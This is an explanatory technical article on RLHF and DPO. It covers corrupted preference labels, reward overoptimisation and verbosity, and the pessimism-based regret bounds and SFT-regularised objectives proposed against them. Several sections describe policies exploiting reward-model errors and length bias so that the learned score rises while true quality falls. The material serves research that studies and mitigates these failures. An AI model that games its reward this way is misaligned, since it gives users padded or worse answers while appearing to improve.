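# Provable protection against corrupted labels, overoptimisation and verbosity in RLHF and DPO

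## Preference training and three ways it fails

Preference training steers a language model towards responses that people judge to be better. It comes after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Two methods dominate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate model of human judgement, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal in a single step. Either method can fail in three ways. The model may learn from wrong labels (corruption), its learned score may rise while the true quality of its answers falls (overoptimisation), or its answers may grow longer without getting better (verbosity).

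Since about 2023, theorists have proposed changes to the training objective that come with a proven bound on the damage these failures can cause. Most of the proposals address one failure. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2025) presented an objective called DPO-COV, named after the initials of the three failures, with a proof meant to cover all of them. These proposals modify the same two objectives, and understanding the changes requires knowing the originals.

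### From preference pairs to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two responses, one of which a labeller has marked as preferred. The preferred (winning) response is usually written $y_w$ and the rejected (losing) one $y_l$. Labellers may be paid annotators, members of the public who upvote answers on a website, or other language models.

RLHF treats these verdicts as noisy readings of an underlying quality, the true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparisons. It sets the chance that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

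$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the model, the probability that labellers pick one response over another depends only on the difference in reward. They pick the better response 73% of the time if its reward is 1 unit higher, and 95% of the time if it is 3 units higher. Some labels therefore go to the worse response, mostly in pairs with similar rewards. The margin of a labelled pair is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one.

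Developers then fit a reward model $r_\phi$, usually the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number. They do so by maximum likelihood, which means looking for the parameters under which the observed labels would have been most probable. In practice they minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to that prompt leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the preference probabilities don't change either.

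The second half of RLHF changes the language model itself. Seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is a policy, $\pi$. The SFT model from which preference training starts is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

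The first term is the average learned reward. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained policy generates. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard algorithm for optimising this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that repeatedly samples responses, scores them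 and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

### The derivation of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can do without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop. Their derivation starts from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

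where the normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The policy $\pi$ appears only in the second part, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself.

This formula is of little use for computing the policy, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. The second step is to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

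$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Third, the awkward term disappears. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is identical in both. The fourth step substitutes what remains into the likelihood of the labels, which yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

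A DPO-trained policy encodes an implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, in its probability ratios to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every reward function can be written in this form, up to differences that don't change the Bradley-Terry preference probabilities. The equivalence between DPO and RLHF holds at their exact optima. A finite network trained for a finite number of updates reaches neither optimum, so the two methods can still produce different models.

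For example, let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110. At the start the policy equals the reference policy, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training steps, the policy's log-probabilities are −115 and −112. The preferred response has gained 5 nats, for an implicit reward of 0.5, and the rejected one has lost 2, for an implicit reward of −0.2. The margin is now 0.7, the modelled probability of the observed label is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$, and the loss is 0.403. The weight on this pair's gradient has also fallen, from 0.05 to $\beta\,\sigma(-0.7) = 0.033$, so pairs that the implicit rewards already order correctly count for less.

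The loss would also be 0.403 if the log-probabilities had dropped to −125 and −122, since the margin is again 0.7. Both responses would then be less likely than before training, and the lost probability would have gone to responses outside the pair, which the label gives no information about.

### Corruption

Preference labels are corrupted when error, noise or manipulation makes them depart from the true reward. Chen and colleagues list inexperience, inattention, personal bias, unclear context and deliberate falsification as causes. In their example of falsification, an annotator for a content-moderation model marks hate speech as the preferable response. Corruption is hard to see during training because a large reward model can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, so the training loss keeps falling. It shows up instead as low accuracy on held-out pairs, or as reward-model rankings that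 a careful second reader rejects.

Researchers usually measure how often labellers disagree, which is different from how often labels are wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a 2020 summarisation project in which researchers and labellers agreed on about 77% of comparisons. It also cites instruction-following work from 2022 in which labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even after a screening that favoured people who shared the researchers' judgement. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares trained in-house experts with annotators from the general public on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference in quality and the other called a tie.

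The Bradley-Terry model predicts much of this disagreement even when no label is corrupt. If all pairs were equally hard and labellers judged independently, agreement of 72.6% would mean that each labeller chose the better response 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley-Terry model with a known reward, and 33.6% of the labels favoured the response with the lower reward.

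Other disagreement comes from taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two data sets and found that annotators clearly disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these disagreements, they traced 38% and 44% respectively to how long or detailed an answer should be, and only 14% and 24% to errors in the responses. A single reward function cannot fit both tastes. Whether the minority's labels count as corrupt depends on whose reward is treated as the true one, which an algorithm cannot decide.

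Annotators who contradict themselves are stronger evidence of corruption. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person scored near-identical material twice. In the PRISM data set, 19.9% of such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale; one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In a second data set, PluriHarms, the figure was 35.7%, but more than half of those comparisons involve prompts that differ in harmfulness. On the prompts with equivalent meaning, about 29% of the scores moved by more than 15 points. Annotators gave these ratings to single items, and they may be more consistent when choosing between two responses side by side.

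Estimates of the noise in widely used training sets vary widely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran error-detection software on five of them. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP. Such software flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, so it also flags close calls and matters of taste. A rate near 50% on a two-way choice probably means that the classifier could not predict the labels, and is a poor estimate of how many are wrong. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that label quality in 2026 still depends heavily on the data set, and that a method that assumes a fixed, low error rate will fit some data sets badly.

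### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when the learned reward rises while true quality falls. The logged reward looks good throughout training, so the decline is visible only when someone measures quality another way, for example by asking people to compare the current model with an earlier checkpoint.

Human comparisons are too expensive for tracing the whole decline, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. Some runs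 used PPO, and others used best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

The proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

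where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. By the same formulas, the whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance in the first case and at about 2.7 times in the second, and beyond that the policy is worse than the one training began with. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a real test. The researchers chose it after seeing data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it held when they went on to $n = 60{,}000$.

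More preference data raised the gold score and narrowed the gap between it and the proxy score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The usual KL penalty in the RLHF objective did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. It made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would have done, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. They also point out that simple independent noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold reward. If such noise were well-behaved, the gold reward would lag behind the proxy but never fall, so the proxy's errors must have a more troublesome structure.

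Overoptimisation also appears in DPO, which has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also describes DPO-type methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward. The evidence for that exact curve is modest, since a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, but the win rate rises and then falls under either curve.

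Overoptimisation persists with larger models. Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-reward design in September 2026 with a judge of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so the 500-fold increase in data raises this term by only 40%. Under their theory, the KL divergence should grow with $\log M$ and no faster. They selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy, so the result concerns the limits of the reward signal more than the behaviour of PPO or DPO. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) still treat overoptimisation in DPO as a known defect that can leave a model worse than it was at the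 start. They add that validation loss is an unreliable signal for when to stop training.

### Verbosity

Verbosity is an increase in response length without a matching gain in quality. The average number of tokens per response climbs during training, which is easy to log. It is harder to tell whether the extra text makes the responses better.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried to separate reward gains due to length from other gains. They used models with 7 billion parameters and three data sets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogue, with machine-made labels). They sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward improved within each bin. Improvement within a bin cannot come from length, and the rest of the improvement comes from the shift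 towards longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over SFT model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already near the length limit before PPO began. The last row shows a control experiment in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with one based only on closeness to a target length. The resulting policy did about as well as ordinary PPO. The judges were language models that may favour long answers, but this cannot fully explain the win rates. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight SFT responses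 gave longer text than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. So training for length, with the KL penalty in place, also changed the answers in other ways that the judges liked. The experiment shows that the learned rewards contributed little beyond length, though some of the added text may still have been useful.

More recent works treat the bias as a current problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it among the common sources of error in preference data, and Pan and colleagues describe automated judges that favour wordy but factually wrong answers. Neither quantifies length growth in present-day models, and the percentages from 2023 should not be applied to these models.

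### How a labelling error becomes a policy error

The failures compound because each stage of training builds on the one before. A reward model learns whatever regularities the labels contain, and the policy then learns to produce the responses that the reward model overrates. Pan and colleagues point out that policy optimisation amplifies the errors in noisy labels instead of suppressing them. The WebGPT figures of Singhal and colleagues show a length bias at every stage. Labellers preferred the longer response in only 55.7% of pairs, but in the reward model trained on those labels, the correlation between score and length among responses to the same prompt was 0.72. After PPO, responses were more than twice as long. The reward model had relied on the easiest pattern in the data, and on all three data sets most of its confident mistakes came from scoring the longer response higher.

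If the reward model overrates a response by $e$, the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective multiplies that response's odds against a correctly rated one by $\exp(e/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148. A bias of 0.005 per token adds up to that error over 100 superfluous tokens. Raising $\beta$ weakens the amplification, but the policy then also learns less from correct rewards.

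Random labelling errors do less harm than this suggests, because they partly cancel when the reward model averages over many pairs, but systematic errors remain. Ghafouri and colleagues found systematic error in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the annotators rated content 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did. A reward model fitted to everyone's scores would therefore be too lenient, and adding more annotators of the same kind would not correct it.

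DPO skips the reward model, but wrong labels still affect training, and their effect grows as the policy learns from other labels to favour the better response. In the worked pair, which has a margin of 0.7, reversing the label would make the gradient weight $0.1 \times \sigma(0.7) = 0.067$, double that of the correct label. In general, the ratio is $e^{m}$ for a policy that favours the better response by a margin $m$, so at a margin of 3 a wrong label has about 20 times the gradient weight of a correct one. The problem is worse for responses that are rare in the data, which theorists describe as poor coverage, because there are few other labels to correct an inflated reward.

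Fixing one failure does not necessarily fix another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimisation remained and may have become worse.

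## What a guarantee for preference training says

A guarantee for a training method is a theorem that limits how much worse the trained policy can be than some other policy. Most guarantees for preference training have the same form. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi_c)\,\big(\text{class complexity} + \log(1/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

The left-hand side is the regret. The true value $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ is the average true reward $r^*$ of its responses to prompts from the training distribution. The trained policy is $\hat\pi$, and $\pi_c$ is the comparison policy, which can be the best policy available, the reference policy, or a hypothetical policy that always gives one kind of answer. Nobody can measure regret directly because the true reward is unobserved.

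### The terms of the bound

Here $n$ is the number of preference pairs. Because of the square root, a developer needs four times as many pairs to halve the bound. If the developer repeatedly collected new pairs, labelled them and trained on them, the bound could fail in a fraction $\delta$ of the repetitions. This fraction is unrelated to the share of bad responses.

Class complexity measures how many different policies (or reward models) the training could have produced. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a bad one fits the labels by luck. For a finite set of candidates, the complexity is the logarithm of their number. A neural network's continuous weights have infinitely many settings, so theorists use a covering number instead, which is the smallest number of candidates such that every other candidate is within a distance $\epsilon$ of one of them. A ball of radius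 $B$ in $d$ dimensions has a covering number of at most $(1+2B/\epsilon)^d$. The logarithm of this is $d\log(1+2B/\epsilon)$, so complexity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, $d$. For a language model with billions of parameters, this makes the bound larger than any possible difference in reward, so the formula shows what regret depends on but can't predict its size.

The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy strays from the responses in the data:

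$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient $C$ equals 1 for the reference policy and is larger for every other policy. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are in verse. A policy that responds only in verse, with the same relative probabilities among those responses as the reference policy, makes each of them 100 times as likely, so $C = 100$. A policy that responds in verse half the time has a coefficient of about 25, because the coefficient grows with the square of the share.

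The denominator should be the policy that generated the responses in the data, and the simplest theorems assume that this was the reference policy. Barla and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails. For example, the responses in UltraFeedback came from a pool of models that included GPT-4, and outside developers cannot compute GPT-4's probabilities.

With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 pairs, $\delta = 0.05$ and the constant $c$ set to 1, the bound on regret is 0.03 against a comparison policy with $C = 1$ and 0.31 against one with $C = 100$. Coverage matters far more than the confidence level, since making $\delta$ a hundred times smaller raises the second figure only to 0.38.

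### How the proof works

Most proofs of such bounds follow the same route, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, set out clearly. It begins with the accuracy of the learned reward $\hat r$ on the data. Preference labels reveal only differences in reward, so the relevant error for two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt is

$$e(x,y,y') = \big[\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big] - \big[r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y')\big].$$

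A standard theorem on maximum likelihood shows that, if the candidates include the true reward, the fitted model predicts label probabilities accurately on average over the data. Since those probabilities depend on reward differences, the differences must be accurate too. When both responses come from the reference policy, the root-mean-square error satisfies

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^2\big]} \;\le\; K\sqrt{\frac{\text{class complexity} + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

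where $K$ depends on the range of the rewards.

A trained policy generates different responses from the reference policy, so the next step carries the error over to another policy $\pi$. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e| = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|e|\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^2\big]} = \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\varepsilon.$$

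The error can therefore grow with the square root of the coverage coefficient. In the example of answers in verse, $C = 100$, so a root-mean-square error of 0.05 can become 0.5. If we count the error of each response on its own, this happens when the reward model overrates every answer in verse by 0.5 and rates everything else correctly. The errors affect only 1% of the data, so the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.5^2} = 0.05$, and a developer who checks the model on held-out data sees little wrong. If a policy writes only verse, however, the reward model overrates every response by 0.5.

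Training pushes the policy towards such errors. If verse is actually no better or worse than other answers, the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 0.1$ still produces verse 60% of the time, up from 1%. This raises the learned reward by 0.3 but leaves the true reward unchanged.

The last step turns reward errors into regret. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the value of a policy under the learned reward, and measure both $J$ and $\hat J$ relative to the reference policy. Then

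$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi) = \underbrace{J(\pi_c)-\hat J(\pi_c)}_{\text{comparison policy underrated}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi_c)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\le\,0} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{trained policy overrated}}.$$

The middle part cannot be positive if training has found the policy with the highest learned value. The comparison policy is underrated by at most $\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}\,\varepsilon$, and the trained policy is overrated by at most $\sqrt{C(\hat\pi)}\,\varepsilon$. The trained policy's coefficient, $C(\hat\pi)$, is the problem, because nobody knows before training which policy will result.

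Pessimism removes it. A pessimistic method values each policy at the low end of what the data allow. In the simplest version, training maximises $\hat J(\pi) - \sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon$ instead of $\hat J(\pi)$. The deduction is at least as large as any overrating, so the trained policy's pessimistic value cannot exceed its true value, and the last part of the sum is no longer positive. In exchange, the method also marks down the comparison policy, which doubles that part of the bound:

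$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi) \le 2\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}\;\varepsilon.$$

Substituting the bound on $\varepsilon$ gives the formula at the start of this section. Barla and colleagues illustrate the principle with two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but much more uncertain estimated reward. Ordinary RLHF and DPO favour that response, while a pessimistic method chooses the safer one.

Practical methods do not know $\varepsilon$. They usually subtract a penalty with an adjustable strength, and the choice of strength affects the guarantee. With a penalty of $\beta C(\pi)$, the same steps give

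$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt{C(\pi_c)}\;\varepsilon + \beta\, C(\pi_c) + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

A strong penalty makes the method too cautious to match the comparison policy, and a weak one lets the policy exploit errors. The best setting, $\beta = \varepsilon/(2\sqrt{C(\pi_c)})$, restores the bound of $2\sqrt{C(\pi_c)}\,\varepsilon$, but it requires knowing how well the data cover the comparison policy. For $C(\pi_c) = 100$, that bound is $20\varepsilon$. A developer who instead sets $\beta = \varepsilon/2$, the best value for $C(\pi_c) = 1$, gets a bound of about $60\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues report the same effect for their method, χPO. Without knowledge of the coefficient, their bound grows with $C(\pi_c)$ rather than with its square root. It therefore matters whether a theorem fixes the penalty before or after the comparison policy is chosen.

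### Single-policy and all-policy coverage

A bound has single-policy coverage if it depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Without pessimism, the proof must account for the worst policy that training might return, so the largest coefficient of any policy in the class replaces $C(\pi_c)$. This is called all-policy coverage.

The difference is large for language models. By Jensen's inequality, $C(\pi) \ge e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. If a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 10 nats, its coefficient is at least 22,000 and the error bound is at least 148 times $\varepsilon$. An all-policy bound must allow for every such policy in the class, even if a much better-covered policy would be good enough.

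With enough data, a bound that relies on single-policy coverage also ensures that training cannot leave the model much worse than it started, because $C = 1$ when the comparison policy is the reference policy. An all-policy bound offers no comparable protection unless the data cover every candidate policy.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) showed in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that plain reward maximisation can fail where pessimism succeeds, so the weaker bound is not merely the result of a clumsy proof. They studied linear rewards, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the response and training estimates the weights $\theta$. Their counterexample has one prompt and four responses. Only two features matter, with true weights of −1 and 0.1.

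| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward | Pairs that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | $n-1$ |
| $a_2$ | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | $n$ |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_4$ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the pairs compare $a_1$ with $a_2$, which differ only in the second feature. The data therefore give a precise estimate of the second weight, but only the single comparison between $a_2$ and $a_3$ provides evidence about the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the labeller prefers the worse response, $a_2$, 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, and a policy that maximises the learned reward picks $a_1$ or $a_2$. Either choice earns at least 1 unit less reward than the best response, $a_4$. More comparisons between $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the average regret stays above 0.1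 however large $n$ becomes.

Their pessimistic method uses the same data. It builds a confidence set of weights that fit the labels well enough, values each policy at its lowest reward over that set, and returns the policy with the highest value. The first weight is uncertain, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ receive low values, but the reward of $a_4$ depends only on the second weight, which is well measured. Regret now shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so in this case the data contained enough information and the earlier algorithm was at fault.

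The best response never appears in the data, and by the definition of $C$ above, a policy that always chooses it would have an infinite coefficient. Zhu and colleagues use a more generous measure suited to linear rewards. With $\Sigma$ as the average of $(\phi_1-\phi_0)(\phi_1-\phi_0)^\top$ over the compared pairs, and leaving out a small regularisation term, their bound is

$$J(\pi_c)-J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{c}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,\pi_c(x))]-v\big)\Big\|.$$

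Here the number of features $d$ is the class complexity and the norm is the coverage term. The norm is small when the data contain many comparisons along the feature directions that the comparison policy relies on. The baseline vector $v$ can be chosen freely, and a common feature vector in the data works well. The number $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve the dependence on $d$, $n$ and coverage by more than a constant factor.

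Linear rewards with fixed features are much simpler than a language model in which every weight can change. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the usual KL penalty serves as pessimism in practice, but Huang and colleagues later proved that it is too weak to do so. The verse example fits this result, because the policy that writes only verse has a KL divergence of just 4.6 nats even though its coverage coefficient is 100.

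### What low regret does not imply

Regret is relative to the comparison policy, so low regret does not imply good answers. If the reference policy solves a mathematics problem once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that always solves it has a coefficient of around 10,000 on that prompt. The bound on regret against that policy is then too loose to be useful. A model can match every well-covered policy and still get the problem wrong.

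The theorem also takes the true reward as given. If labellers sincerely prefer padded answers, padding raises $r^*$, and a policy with low regret will pad. If some labels do not follow $r^*$ at all, the first step of the proof fails, and the bound applies only if the method accounts for corruption.

Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety, because regret is an average over prompts. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the trained policy gives the worst possible response to one prompt in 1,000. Those responses add at most 0.001 to its regret, even if they include instructions for a serious crime. A developer who must rule out such responses needs a different kind of evidence.

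Guarantees that require only single-policy coverage depend on the assumption that a single reward explains the preferences. Huang and colleagues dropped this assumption, which allows cycles where labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They constructed two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, and the probability ratio never exceeds 2. Every algorithm fails by at least a fixed amount on one of the two problems, however many pairs it receives.

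### The factor exponential in the reward range

The constant in these bounds usually contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. This factor arises because labels give information about the probability of preferring one response, which the proof has to convert into a difference in reward. The logistic curve relating the two is almost flat at its ends, where very different rewards produce nearly the same labels.

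The slope of the curve at a reward difference $z$ is $\sigma'(z) = 1/(2+e^{z}+e^{-z})$. If rewards span a range $R$, all differences lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the slope is never less than its value at the ends. For any two differences $z_1$ and $z_2$ in that interval, it follows that

$$|z_1-z_2| \;\le\; \big(2+e^{R}+e^{-R}\big)\,\big|\sigma(z_1)-\sigma(z_2)\big|.$$

The multiplier is 5 for a range of 1, 150 for a range of 5 and about 22,000 for a range of 10. According to the proof by Zhu and colleagues, it is the $1/\gamma$ in their bound. The exponent varies between theorems. For a range of $R$, Huang and colleagues have a factor of $e^{2R}$, which exceeds 22,000 when the range is only 5.

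The inequality describes the worst case, but reward differences do get harder to tell apart as they grow. Differences of 0 and 1 give preference rates of 50% and 73%, and the gap between those rates exceeds the sampling error after about five labels. Differences of 5 and 6 give rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, and it takes about 370 labels for that gap to exceed the sampling error.

Huang and colleagues call the factor an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and note that it appears in all earlier work. Theorists conjecture that offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, cannot avoid it, and a small example shows why. Suppose response $a$ has a reward of 10, $b$ has 9 and $c$ has 0, and the data contain 500 comparisons of $a$ with $c$ and 500 of $b$ with $c$. There is a 92% chance that $c$ loses every comparison. The labels would then look the same if the rewards of $a$ and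 $b$ were swapped, so no method could tell which is better, even though the data cover both responses with 500 pairs each. The number of labels needed to separate them grows roughly as $e^{R}$.

This data set was deliberately chosen to be uninformative. If the reference policy generates both responses in each pair, some pairs will compare $a$ with $b$ directly, and a few dozen of those would be enough to answer the question. The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues also doesn't establish whether the exponential factor is necessary. The bound doesn't contain the factor, because the hard cases in its proof have rewards close to zero, where the curve is steepest. Methods that collect new preferences during training can obtain the comparison of $a$ with $b$, and some provably remove the factor.

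## Adding a fine-tuning loss against overoptimisation

Adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss is the simplest change to DPO that comes with a bound on overoptimisation. DPO widens the margin between the two responses in each pair, and the SFT loss raises the probability of the preferred response. Other researchers had already combined the two losses in practice before *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu et al., 2024) derived the combination from the principle of pessimism. The paper calls the method regularised preference optimisation (RPO), and it is also known as DPO+SFT.

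A policy can minimise the DPO loss and still often give a bad response. In a toy example, one prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, which the reference policy produces 45%, 45% and 10% of the time. The data consist of a single pair, in which the labeller preferred the first response to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when the second response has zero probability, however the policy divides the rest between the first and the third. A policy that gives the third response half the time therefore minimises the loss. With the SFT term, the only solution is to give the first response every time.

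This remedy relies on the label being right. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller would prefer the second response 38% of the time. If that happened, RPO would always give the second response, which is worth 0.5. The SFT term keeps the policy away from responses that nobody has compared, but it can't correct a wrong label.

### From a worst-case reward to an SFT term

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues values each policy at its lowest reward over a confidence set, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Liu and colleagues replace the confidence set with a price. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the class of candidate rewards and $\mathcal{L}(r)$ the average negative log-likelihood of the labels under the reward $r$. Their starting point is

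$$\max_\pi\,\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Big\{\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}(r)\Big\}.$$

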